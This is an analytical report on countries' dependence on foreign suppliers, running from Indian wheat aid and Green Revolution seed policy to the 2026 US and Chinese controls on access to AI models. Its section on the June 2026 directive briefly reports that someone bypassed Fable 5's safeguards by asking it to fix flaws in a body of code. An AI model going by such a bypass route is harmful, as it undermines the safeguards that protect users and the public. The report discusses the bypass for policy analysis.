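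A small second supplier can therefore greatly reduce a dominant country's power. Suppose the dominant country's share of the foreign AI falls from 95 to 85 per cent and a rival's share grows from 5 to 15 per cent. This shift moves less than 0.2 per cent of the buyer's total input spending, but it cuts the dominant country's power by more than a third. The rival's power rises by less than the dominant country's falls, from only 0.2 to 0.6 log points.

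Clayton and colleagues claim that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if a rival supplier has even 10 per cent of the market. That is too strong for this AI example, where the dominant country keeps nearly two-thirds of its power after its share falls to 85 per cent. It would lose half its power if it had started at 99 per cent. The benefit of a second supplier depends on how close the first one was to full control and whether buyers can use the alternative.

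Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimate that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from goods. The United States and its allies together often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a country buys from abroad. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps to explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect, though Russia's large oil and gas earnings may also have softened them.

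A second supplier is useful only if it would keep selling when the first one stopped. A country that moves some of its spending from an American supplier to an allied one gains little protection if the American government can persuade its allies to join a cut-off. India had some help from other suppliers in the winter of 1966–67, when Canada and Australia each promised up to 150,000 tonnes of grain while Johnson delayed American shipments. By insisting that other donors share the burden, Johnson also gave India more suppliers and so reduced the American share of its supply, on which his leverage depended.

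A country could instead build up its own industry. In the AI example, raising the domestic share from 10 to 20 per cent, with the dominant country still controlling 95 per cent of the rest, would reduce the dominant country's power from 10.3 to 8.8 log points. Spending a similar amount on a second foreign supplier would reduce it to 6.6. The difference comes from the assumption that foreign models can replace one another more easily than domestic models can replace them. If domestic models could replace foreign ones just as easily, the two policies would protect the country almost equally.

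Complete separation would be much more expensive. Some products become cheaper or more useful as more people use them, and a country that makes its own version gives up part of that benefit. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, every country protects itself by abandoning the shared system, and all of them end up worse off than if no country had made threats or needed protection. They argue for identifying the few inputs that one country almost wholly controls and adding another supplier of those, while trading normally in everything else.

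The same reasoning gives the dominant country a motive for restraint. If it makes heavy demands, its customers will pay for alternatives and its power will shrink. Clayton and colleagues used AI models to read what company executives told investors, and found that Chinese firms responded to American restrictions on chips by doing more of their own research. A supplier can also discourage alternatives by selling cheaply, since few people will invest in a domestic rival to a cheap import. Cheap American wheat may have had that effect on Indian farming before 1965.

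### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has reliable estimates of σ and ς for AI, and the estimated loss from a cutoff depends heavily on them. If they were 6 and 3 instead of 3 and 1.5, cutting off 95 per cent of the foreign supply would reduce profits by 4.0 log points. If they were 2 and 1.2, the loss would be 20.8 log points. The true values probably also differ between uses. A company that uses a model to draft marketing emails could switch more easily than a hospital that has tested and approved one for reading scans.

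The formula includes only the buyer's losses, but a supplier that carries out its threat also loses sales and perhaps an ally. Bowles repeatedly reminded Johnson of this when he warned about Soviet influence. Two suppliers with the same score could therefore have very different bargaining power if losing the customer would hurt one much more than the other.

The formula also omits indirect dependence. Clayton and colleagues do not, for example, trace the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to the United States. The formula would count an AI model that a country trained at home as a domestic alternative even if the model ran entirely on American chips, and would therefore understate American power. The United States could threaten to withhold both the chips and its own models, as it could once withhold both wheat and dollar loans from India.

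The calculation also holds prices constant, which is reasonable when one small country loses its supply. If many countries lost theirs at once, they would turn to the same remaining suppliers, who might raise prices or run out of computing power.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to adjust, which is its most important omission for a government worried about a cut-off. Clayton and colleagues assume that producers have already found the best substitutes they can and reorganised their work around them. In the first days after an AI service stopped, a firm might have no substitute connected and no staff who knew how to use one. Its loss could be much larger than the formula gives, though perhaps not for long.

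Johnson's leverage came largely from this early period. India could grow more grain, but that would take months. When Rostow wrote to Johnson in October 1966, Rostow expected a delay to reduce shipments to India in November and December. Indian farmers would be sowing their next wheat crop in those months and would not harvest it until spring.

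## Which farm policies kept decisions in local hands?

India's cereal imports fell from 10 million tonnes in 1966–67 to 3 million by the early 1970s, according to *The Green Revolution*. Seed from an American programme in Mexico was helping India end its reliance on the wheat that President Johnson released in small instalments. To secure its own supply from foreign seed, a country has to breed varieties suited to its fields, multiply the seed, make the fertiliser and pay for it all. It also has to be able to refuse a supplier whose terms are bad. India did the first two well and fairly cheaply, but the rest cost far more. China, Brazil, the Philippines and Mexico each fell short on some of these requirements too.

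### Breeding wheat for Indian fields

Indian scientists wanted short wheat years before they saw Borlaug's. In the mid-1950s researchers at the Indian Agricultural Research Institute in Delhi tried several ways of shortening the plant, including radiation. They succeeded, but the heads of grain shrank too. M.S. Swaminathan, a geneticist at the institute, then learned of the Japanese dwarf wheats and wrote to the breeder in Washington State who was using them. The breeder sent seed but warned that the winter wheat might not flower in Delhi, and suggested asking Borlaug. In 1961 Swaminathan and a colleague studied Borlaug's short wheats in an international disease trial and asked for more.

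According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, India received about 100 kilograms of each of four Mexican wheat varieties in the autumn of 1963, along with more than 600 small samples. The four varieties were ready for farmers to grow, but the samples mattered more in the long run because they gave breeders something to choose from. Many came from recent crosses that had not settled, so seeds from a single plant still grew into plants of different colour, height and resistance to disease.

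Scientists sowed the seed that season at six places, from Ludhiana in Punjab to Indore in central India and Pusa in Bihar. They needed many sites because a wheat that does best in one district may fail in another with different heat, soil or strains of rust, a fungal disease. Plant pathologists picked out the lines that resisted Indian rusts, and agronomists worked out how deep to sow the short plants and when to water them first. A biochemist tested the flour. The Mexican wheats had red grain, which Indian buyers disliked for chapatis, the flat bread of north India, so breeders looked for amber grain among the lines that did not yet breed true. Two of their selections became the varieties Kalyan Sona and Sonalika.

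Mexican breeders made the cross that produced Kalyan Sona, but Indian breeders chose the plants. The Rockefeller Archive Center undersells the Indian work by describing the wheat as a Mexican cross, No. 8156, that India renamed. Pakistani breeders chose a different wheat, Mexipak, from the same cross.

In 1964 Swaminathan proposed a thousand demonstrations on small farms. He wanted poor farmers because neighbours would attribute a rich farmer's success to money. The agriculture ministry had doubts, but its minister, Subramaniam, overruled them. The small farmers harvested 4 to 5 tonnes per hectare, while the comparison plots yielded less than one. Demonstrations organised to persuade people probably overstate the seed's advantage, but the gap was large enough that much of it would remain even if the results were considerably inflated.

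India still depended on foreign germplasm. Kalyan Sona lost its resistance to rust in the 1970s, and PBW 343, the leading wheat of north-western India around 2000, came from another cross made at CIMMYT. India kept importing breeding material for decades, but its own breeders decided how to use it.

Many of those breeders came to work at new agricultural universities, the first of which opened at Pantnagar in 1960. They were modeled on American land-grant colleges, which combine teaching, research and advice to farmers. *Reorienting Land Grant System of Agricultural Education in India*, published by NAAS, India's academy of agricultural sciences, holds that the Green Revolution would have been impossible without these universities, but NAAS was praising its own members' institutions. *U.S. Technical Assistance To Support Indian Agricultural Development* (1972), a report by GAO, the audit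 office of the US Congress, is more detached. It describes six American universities advising eight Indian ones, and an American team helping to set up a laboratory to improve the taste and cooking of the new wheat.

The auditors also found that Indian officials were increasingly unwilling to take American advice on how to run the universities. At one university, nobody had ever asked the head of the American team for advice. His team still drew up a list of changes, including a five-year plan and control over the state's farm research. When the university's chief executive presented the list, an Indian government official protested that the Americans had no business recommending such things. The university eventually made most of the changes. GAO treated the officials' reluctance as an obstacle, and it did cause delay, but it also suggests that India could accept foreign experts without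 letting them make the decisions.

### Chinese rice and Brazilian soybeans

China bred its first short rice without the international centres. In 1956 farmers in Guangdong province noticed a naturally short rice plant and kept its seed. Breeders there crossed another short local rice with a taller one and had a new variety by 1959, seven years before IR8. Geneticists later traced the shortness of the Chinese and Taiwanese plants to defects in the same gene.

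Hybrid rice was harder because rice pollinates itself, so breeders needed a mother plant that made no working pollen. In 1970 a member of Yuan Longping's breeding team found one among wild rice on Hainan. The breeding system they developed uses three lines: a sterile mother line, a second line that pollinates it to produce more sterile plants, and a third, called a restorer, whose pollen produces fertile hybrid seed. Farmers began planting the hybrids widely in 1976. Several of the best early restorers were IRRI varieties, such as IR24, so even China's own hybrid rice was bred partly from foreign varieties.

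Brazil had different problems, which nobody abroad had much reason to solve. Soybeans flower in response to long nights, so a variety from the southern United States, planted near the equator, flowers while it is still small and yields little. Embrapa, a research corporation that Brazil's government opened in 1973, worked with other Brazilian breeders on soybeans that grow for longer before flowering. Its scientists also worked out how to farm the Cerrado, a vast savannah whose acid soil contains enough dissolved aluminium to stunt roots. The soil needed a lot of lime and phosphate.

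Brazil's soybean harvest rose from about 1.5 million tonnes in 1970 to 15 million in 1980 and more than 30 million in 2000. Embrapa deserves less credit for the early growth than it often gets. Most of that growth was in the subtropical south, where American varieties already did fairly well, and the tropical varieties spread mainly from about 1980. The later expansion into the Cerrado is much harder to explain without the tropical varieties.

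After Brazil passed a plant variety law in 1997 and legalised genetically modified soybeans in the following decade, Embrapa lost most soybean seed sales to private companies, many of them foreign. Brazil had learned to grow the crop where it wanted, but public control of the seed did not last.

### Germplasm for smaller countries

A small country can't afford to make thousands of crosses a year in the hope that a few will be useful, so the international centres made them for everyone. Each year they sent sets of promising lines, called nurseries, to any national programme that wanted them. Local scientists planted the lines, reported the results and kept whatever suited them, as a finished variety or as a parent. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin found that more than a third of the modern varieties released in developing countries between 1960 and 2000 came from crosses made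 at the centres.

This sharing rested on custom until patents and breeders' rights made seed more valuable. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity then recognised each state's authority over its own genetic resources, and some governments began to restrict access. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001 and in force since 2004, was meant to keep the exchange going. Breeders in member countries can obtain samples of the 64 food crops and forages it covers under a standard contract, but they may not claim rights that restrict access to the material "in the form received". A company that develops a variety from a sample, and then stops other breeders from using that variety, owes 0.77 per cent of its sales to a common fund.

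The treaty has several gaps. Its list of crops omits groundnuts, tomatoes and soybeans, the crop behind Brazil's best-known success. Companies could avoid the payment by breeding from their own collections or by leaving a variety open to other breeders, and the fund received very little from them in its first decade. The phrase "in the form received" could allow someone to patent a gene isolated from a shared seed. Breeders can now work from published genetic sequences without ordering seed, which the 2001 text did not clearly cover.

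Even if breeding lines had been shared perfectly, the smallest countries would have had difficulty using them, because a nursery is of little use without people to plant it, compare the lines and multiply seed from the best one.

### Multiplying seed in India and Mexico

A breeder may have a few kilograms of a new variety when farmers need thousands of tonnes. Specialist growers first multiply the breeder's seed under close supervision, and other growers multiply it again for sale. At each stage inspectors check that the seed is still the right variety and will germinate.

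India gave the job of producing seed to a state company, the National Seeds Corporation, which it set up in March 1963, before the first large import of Mexican wheat. Scientists also persuaded Jounti, a village outside Delhi, to grow seed of the new wheats for other farmers. American advisers drafted minimum standards for certified seed, devised a single tag for it and helped design a seed-cleaning machine. According to GAO, the advisers had started badly, taking the first nine to twelve months to settle with Indian officials what they were supposed to do.

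A much bigger scheme followed in the Tarai, a belt of land below the Himalayas near the university at Pantnagar. The government told the Parliament of India (1968) that it would cost 200 million rupees, about $27 million, and would produce 56,000 tons of seed a year when complete, three times the size of the 1966 import. The Uttarakhand Seeds and Tarai Development Corporation dates the launch to June 1969, with World Bank assistance, and says that the government and the Bank used it as the model for projects in five other states. The 56,000 tons was a forecast, and the corporation's praise for itself should count for little. The decision by the government and the Bank to fund more projects after seeing the first is better evidence than that praise.

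India let private seed companies grow alongside the public ones. Access to Seeds Index's *National Seeds Corporation* describes an increasingly competitive market in which the state company still has a solid share.

Mexico started from a similar position but did not keep its state seed company. *Perspectivas de desarrollo de la industria semillera de maíz en México* (Luna Mena, Hinojosa Rodríguez and colleagues, 2012) describes how a 1961 law put plant breeding in the hands of the national research institute and required it to pass new varieties to a state company, PRONASE, for multiplication. Private companies found the law restrictive and campaigned against it. A new law in 1991 let them breed and sell seed freely, and the government gradually dismantled PRONASE. Between 1989 and 1995, seed production fell from 350,000 to 163,000 tonnes for all crops and from 28,000 to 15,000 tonnes for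 maize.

Luna Mena and colleagues blame the law, but their figures don't fully support this. Maize seed production kept growing for two years after 1991, and by 1997 it had jumped to 43,000 tonnes. The low point in 1995 came just after the peso collapsed, when farmers had little money for seed. Mexico lost control of its maize seed but had no lasting drop in supply.

The shares of maize seed sales in the table come from *Análisis de la estructura del sector y la asociación público-privada de semillas* (Donnet, López-Becerril and colleagues, 2020), which combines earlier studies with original surveys.

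| Year | Public sector | Mexican companies | Multinationals | Total seed (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13% | 17% | 70% | 32,600 |
| 2009 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 45,000 |
| 2011 | – | 24% | 76% | about 63,000 |
| 2016 | – | 31% | 69% | 85,263 |

The loss of public breeding probably mattered more than the loss of PRONASE's sales. Hybrids bred by public institutions still made up 31 per cent of maize seed in 1993, much of it sold by private companies, but only 5 per cent by 2016. *Corn seed industries of Central America and Mexico* (1994) found that small national companies depended crucially on public breeding material. When public breeding shrank, these companies lost their source of new products.

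In 2011 CIMMYT, Mexican research institutes and national seed companies formed a consortium to share breeding lines and test them together. Donnet and colleagues, whose study was part of a CIMMYT programme, suggest that the consortium helped the Mexican companies recover. It may have, but their market share had already risen from 5 per cent in 2009 to 24 per cent in the consortium's first year, before it could have put much new seed on sale. Part of that rise may also be due to a change in how researchers collected the figures. Hybrids developed through the consortium made up only 3 per cent of all maize seed in 2016. Dominguez Mendez likewise found that the consortium produced many competitive hybrids but that they won a limited share of the market.

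Mexico's government is now trying to rebuild the public seed production it shut down. It has created a new state seed company, PROSEBIEN, on PRONASE's old premises in Zacatecas, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Mexico creates state seed company to reduce dependence on imported seeds*. HoyTamaulipas' *Impulsan siembra de frijol para 146 mil hectáreas en Durango y Zacatecas* (2026) reports that the farm ministry began distributing more than 5,300 tonnes of certified bean seed in July 2026. Beans are easier to start with than maize because they mostly pollinate themselves and growers can save the seed. A public company would need good parent lines to compete in hybrid maize, and Mexico has left their development to others for thirty years.

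### Making fertiliser

Indian factories made about 0.8 million tonnes of nitrogen fertilizer in 1970–71, a little over half of what farmers used. In 1990–91 they made 7 million tonnes, nearly nine-tenths of what farmers used. State companies and cooperatives built most of the plants. For a while this gave India real control over its fertilizer supply, because much of the gas came from new offshore fields near Bombay. Demand then outgrew the domestic gas supply, and plants that had replaced imported urea came to run on imported fuel.

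China first relied on more than a thousand small factories that made ammonium bicarbonate, a weak fertiliser that loses much of its nitrogen to the air. But local workshops could build the equipment, and the factories used Chinese coal. In 1972 and 1973, as part of a $4.3 billion programme to buy foreign equipment, China ordered thirteen very large ammonia and urea plants from Japanese, French and American suppliers, including the American engineering company M.W. Kellogg. These plants made far better fertiliser, and Chinese engineers learned to build others like them.

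A country that buys a factory still needs spare parts and expertise from the seller, but the seller can't stop next month's output by holding back a shipment. China's advantage over India came later and had more to do with geology, since most Chinese urea plants now use domestic coal. China has also become a large exporter that can itself hold back supplies.

Brazil reduced soybean farmers' need for nitrogen fertiliser to almost nothing instead of supplying it. Its scientists selected strains of bacteria that live in soybean roots and take nitrogen from the air. The bacteria can't make phosphate or potash, however, and Brazil still imports most of the fertiliser it uses.

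### Paying farmers or lending to them

In 1968 Indian farmers harvested about 4 million extra tonnes of wheat, most of it a red Mexican variety. The government's price commission wanted to pay five rupees more per 100 kilograms for amber grain. This would have penalised the farmers who had adopted the new seed first, and probably discouraged them from sowing it again before enough amber seed was available. The agriculture minister, Jagjivan Ram, instead announced a single minimum price of 65 rupees for all wheat.

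A guaranteed price indirectly helps farmers buy inputs, because it makes them and their lenders more confident that the harvest will cover the cost of fertiliser. But it helps only those with grain to sell and some way to buy inputs months earlier. According to GAO, 77 per cent of Indian farms were under seven and a half acres, and banks were unwilling to lend to them. The US aid agency disputed this and argued that small farms did well when they could get credit. Neither agency had good figures on how many small farmers were using the new methods.

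The Philippines put credit first. Floods and then drought had ruined its rice harvests in 1972, and it could not buy enough rice abroad. In May 1973 President Ferdinand Marcos launched Masagana 99, which offered small farmers loans without collateral to buy the full input package, with field staff to supervise them. The name combines the Tagalog word for "bountiful" with the target yield of 99 sacks (about 4.4 tonnes) per hectare. The proposal came from an IRRI specialist, a Philippine university researcher and an employee of Shell Chemical, which sold part of the package and had supplied the chemicals for the trials.

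The country became self-sufficient in rice in 1976 and exported some the next year. In *Palay, Policy and Public Administration*, Smith (1989) tested how much of this the programme's main policies explained. Smith was an American adviser who had helped design the programme's reporting system, so he had the data and some reason to think well of the programme. He compared provinces and found no correlation between yields and either credit per hectare or field staff per farmer.

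Credit may still have helped, since every province in the programme had some, and farmers may have needed a first loan without gaining from a bigger one. But there doesn't seem to have been a national breakthrough in yields either. Between 1972 and 1976 the rice area rose from 3.3 to 3.7 million hectares and output from 5.3 to 6.4 million tonnes, so area grew by about 12 per cent and output per hectare by only about 8 per cent. Smith concluded that the country would not have reached self-sufficiency without expanding its rice area. He suspected that a radio campaign had taught farmers the new methods more effectively than the field staff had, but nobody had collected data on it.

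Loan repayment fell from 94 per cent in the first season to 74 per cent in the fifth, then rose to 78 per cent in the sixth. The true rates were lower because banks counted a loan as repaid when they replaced it with a new one. Inquirer's *Doing Masagana right*, an opinion column, puts repayment at 35 per cent by 1980. By a 1981 estimate, borrowers received about a third of the subsidy and the lending institutions kept the rest. Farmers who had defaulted could no longer borrow from the banks and went back to moneylenders.

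A price guarantee costs the government most when harvests are good, but a loan programme loses the most money when crops fail. Under Masagana 99, small farmers in the Philippines borrowed against each season's crop in a country that has typhoons nearly every year.

### Refusing a supplier

In late 1966 Indira Gandhi asked Swaminathan how soon India could build a stock of 10 million tonnes of grain, about as much as it had just imported in a year. He told her India could have one by the early 1970s if farmers got a good price. Most of India's grain stores stood near the ports because imported wheat arrived there, and the government began planning new ones in wheat-growing regions.

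India missed the target, and in 1973 it had to borrow 2 million tonnes of wheat from the Soviet Union. Stocks passed 10 million tonnes later in the decade. Still, India was already less exposed by 1971. When the United States suspended about $80 million in loans that December, during India's war with Pakistan, it could no longer threaten city rations as it had in 1966. The war lasted only two weeks, so this was a mild test.

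A country can ban a product more easily than it can stop depending on the company that sells it. Mexico has banned the planting of genetically modified maize. *La prohibición del maíz transgénico no frenó a Bayer en México* (Malacara, 2026) reports that Bayer's head in the country says the ban has done the company no harm, because its research there had turned to conventional hybrids. Its new product is a short maize plant. The ban achieved its purpose of controlling what kind of maize Mexican farmers may grow, but they still buy much of their seed from the same few companies. Similarly, India's price caps made the old cotton technology cheaper but could not make Monsanto supply the next one.

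### Size, science and foreign money

The size of India, China and Brazil may explain their success better than any policy does. Breeding a variety costs about the same whether farmers plant it on ten thousand hectares or ten million. A large country also contains many climates, so its breeders can run varied trials without going abroad. However, Mexico and the Philippines also had large populations, about 50 and 40 million in the early 1970s, while Taiwan had only around 10 million when its breeders released one of the first short tropical rices in the 1950s.

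A stronger rival explanation is that these places already had capable agricultural researchers. Taiwan had inherited good research stations from Japanese rule. Indian breeders had worked on wheat since the early 1900s, and they recognised the value of Borlaug's plants in 1961 because they had already tried and failed to make something similar. A country without such people might have bought the seed and done well for a few years, but would probably not have produced Kalyan Sona. Brazil also had serious agricultural research long before Embrapa, at an institute in Campinas founded in 1887.

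American technical assistance to Indian farming was $5.4 million in the 1971 financial year, according to GAO, while India spent $610 million a year on its farm programmes. GAO concluded that success depended almost entirely on India's own efforts. But the $5.4 million understates foreign support, because it leaves out American food and loans, the World Bank and the private foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation's work was very useful for what it cost. The foundation supplied seed, trained scientists and persuaded Indian researchers to meet every year and compare results across the country.

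According to GAO, India's wheat yield rose by 42 per cent between 1961 and 1970, while its rice yield rose by 6 per cent. The same ministers, universities and seed corporation served both crops, so good policy alone can't have produced the wheat boom. The Mexican wheats happened to suit irrigated fields in the north-west, while the early short rice varieties coped badly with monsoon conditions. Some of the gap may also reflect weaker execution, because the rice programme lacked laboratory equipment and its breeders had just 35 acres to work with.

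Mexico is the best evidence that policy still mattered, because its size and scientific history did not change when its policy did. It had the oldest of these programmes and hosted an international maize centre, yet public institutions lost most of their role in the maize seed market within a generation of the 1991 law. The law can't explain the whole decline, because free trade with the United States and tight budgets came in the same years, and multinational companies had very good hybrids to sell. Most likely, size and older scientific skill determined which countries could develop their own varieties, and steady public funding determined which of them kept that ability.

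### Who decided on the farm?

A government can free itself from foreign suppliers and still leave its farmers with less choice than before. In China, officials and commune leaders largely decided what farmers grew until the early 1980s. The country already had the seeds and factories when it returned farming to individual households, a change to which the economist Justin Yifu Lin attributed about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

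The Philippines was under martial law during Masagana 99, and Smith records that officials saw this as an advantage because they could expect more cooperation. The government jailed some prominent borrowers who had not repaid, including an elected village leader. In South Korea, officials pressed farmers to plant Tongil, a high-yielding rice bred with IRRI's help. Many people disliked its taste, and farmers largely abandoned it after a disease outbreak in 1978 and a very cold summer in 1980.

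Indian farmers had more freedom. They could save and swap seed, a right the 2001 plant variety law later protected, and nobody could order them to plant wheat. Government prices still strongly influenced their choices, and most farmers had no say in which crops the universities worked on. The plant treaty leaves farmers' rights to each government, so a country can receive shared germplasm without letting its farmers share seed.

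Some Mexican maize growers, by contrast, kept control of their seed but had low yields. In 1996 farmers sowed their own saved seed on 80 per cent of the country's maize land. In Oaxaca's central valleys and the south-eastern highlands, hybrids still covered only 12 per cent of rain-fed maize in 2013. Growers there did not depend on any seed company, foreign or Mexican. They harvested 1.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 5.2 in the hybrid-growing west, although the west's better land and rain account for part of the difference. Public breeders had given them few varieties worth switching to.

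The table compares the policies by what they allowed a country to do.

| Policy | Ability it preserved | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site trials and local selection (India) | Breed: adapt imported material and replace it | Low beside the $610 million a year India spent on farm programmes | Strong for wheat, weak for rice before 1970 |
| Tropical soybean research (Brazil) | Breed for land that foreign breeders ignored | Decades of public research, plus lime and phosphate for the soil | Strong after 1980, but private companies later took most seed sales |
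| International centres and the 2001 treaty | Breed without paying for every cross | Shared among donors | Strong where a country had its own breeders; the treaty omits major crops |
| Public seed farms (India) | Multiply seed | 200 million rupees planned for the Tarai project | Fairly strong: India built similar projects in five more states |
| State seed company (Mexico) | Multiply seed, while it lasted | Restrictions on private breeders | Moderate: public share fell to zero by 2009, but total supply grew, as Donnet and colleagues found |
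| Domestic fertiliser plants (India, China) | Make inputs | Very high | Mixed: China has coal, while India now imports most of the gas its plants use |
| Guaranteed prices and grain stocks (India) | Pay for inputs and refuse food aid | Heavy subsidies, and farmers tied to wheat and rice | Strong for food supply, though stocks came later than planned |
| Loans without collateral (Philippines) | Pay for inputs, for a few seasons | Unpaid loans and indebted farmers | Weak: Smith found no link between credit and yields |
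| Ban on planting modified maize (Mexico) | Refuse a product | Possible loss of useful traits | Weak as a way of refusing the supplier: Bayer sells conventional hybrids |

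## How can access to a foreign AI model be withdrawn or changed?

An AI company can cut off its API customers the same day, faster than President Johnson could cut India's wheat supply by stopping shipments. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did so on the orders of the US government. Such orders are still rare. Companies change access much more often for their own reasons, by retiring models, raising prices or rewriting licences.

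### The American directive of June 2026

Anthropic's most advanced models that month were Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which it released to a smaller group. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department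 had sent the letter.

American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. A company can apply this rule to an engineer who wants to read a blueprint, but applying it to an online service is much harder. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. One American firm's account may serve engineers from a dozen countries, and a coding tool may send requests to the model without anyone logging in. As Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* notes, Anthropic had no way to apply the rule immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

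All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a company that used Fable 5 to draft letters could switch to an older one and lose little. Greenberg Traurig thought the order mattered most to firms that had built the models into their own software, especially if that software automatically adopted the newest version. Security teams probably had more trouble finding a substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

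The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders can't check its account against the government's evidence. But if Anthropic was right, foreign customers have more reason to worry, because weak evidence was enough to cut them off.

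### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, and only to a few users. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it could release the model to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). DW describes these partners as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms first and promised to restore it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", according to Free Press Journal.

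In return, Anthropic promised to look for security problems proactively and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Johnson had wanted concessions from India, but these came from an American company. The June case is evidence that Washington can cut off foreign users quickly, but not that it has used AI to change another country's policy.

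Greenberg Traurig considers the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had taken a different approach in January 2025, requiring licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the largest closed models. Its rule made exceptions for close allies and included a 120-day grace period, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). The rule restricted where companies could send the weights, but did not stop foreigners from using the models over the internet. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and then began promoting exports of American AI. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) therefore treats the June directive as a reversal. The directive also went further than the Biden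 rule by restricting ordinary use and making no exception for allies.

### American access before release

A government can also influence foreign access before a model goes on sale. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI still limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

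Lawfare concludes that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. One directive and one request are thin evidence of a licensing system, and companies have their own reasons to let the government test a model, since testing may catch a dangerous flaw. But a company that has watched Anthropic lose its two best products for almost three weeks may not feel free to refuse a request. In early November, the administration was declining to release information about the framework, The Information reported, so a foreign customer can't find out what would delay a model or who would get it first.

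Early government access affects organizations that depend on the next model, not a hospital or ministry that is happy with its current one. For example, while waiting for access to a new model, a bank in Brazil might have to defend itself for several weeks against attackers who already have that model's capabilities.

### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. News reports often conflated two measures in Announcement No. 48, which China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) issued with the science ministry.

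The first measure was a draft in which the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including the 23 in AI, to China's list of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. They invited comments until 15 November. The second measure took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. This applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The company must name the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal.

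Through registration, the government learns what is leaving the country, but the announcement sets no test that an exporter must pass. "Approval" may therefore be the wrong word for what DeepSeek and MiniMax, two large Chinese AI developers, obtained the following week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) used the word to describe a statement by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the statement as saying that the two companies had "successfully completed the registration process" and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately commented.

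MiniMax's overseas registration covered only some of its recent and forthcoming models, according to the Chinese financial news report *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (财联社, 2026). A foreign firm that builds on MiniMax can't assume that every later model will be covered.

### Using a model online and moving it abroad

The draft would regulate moving restricted technology out of China, but would leave foreigners free to use technology that stays in China. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson applied this distinction to the different ways companies sell AI abroad, in the ministry's published answers to reporters. The table shows how the draft would treat a model on the restricted list.

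| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Licence, granted automatically |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
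| Other local installation abroad | Licence |

Stan reports that Yuyuan Tantian published thresholds for large models. The catalogue would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Separate rules would apply to models of any size, banning the export of those trained on what China classes as "core data" and restricting the export of those trained on "important data".

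Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it over the size limit, but the draft would not apply to it because the model is already public. Moonshot uploaded its full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A successor of the same size would need a licence. The spokesperson promised that licences for open releases would be granted more or less on filing, so Moonshot might only have to do some paperwork, but officials would still have a regular opportunity to refuse.

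*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, though it wasn't doing so. Beijing had that ability before October. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the government could already stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and so must have considered the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Chinese officials had also been discussing limits on foreign access since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, which advised firms that depend on a Chinese open model to line up a backup supplier.

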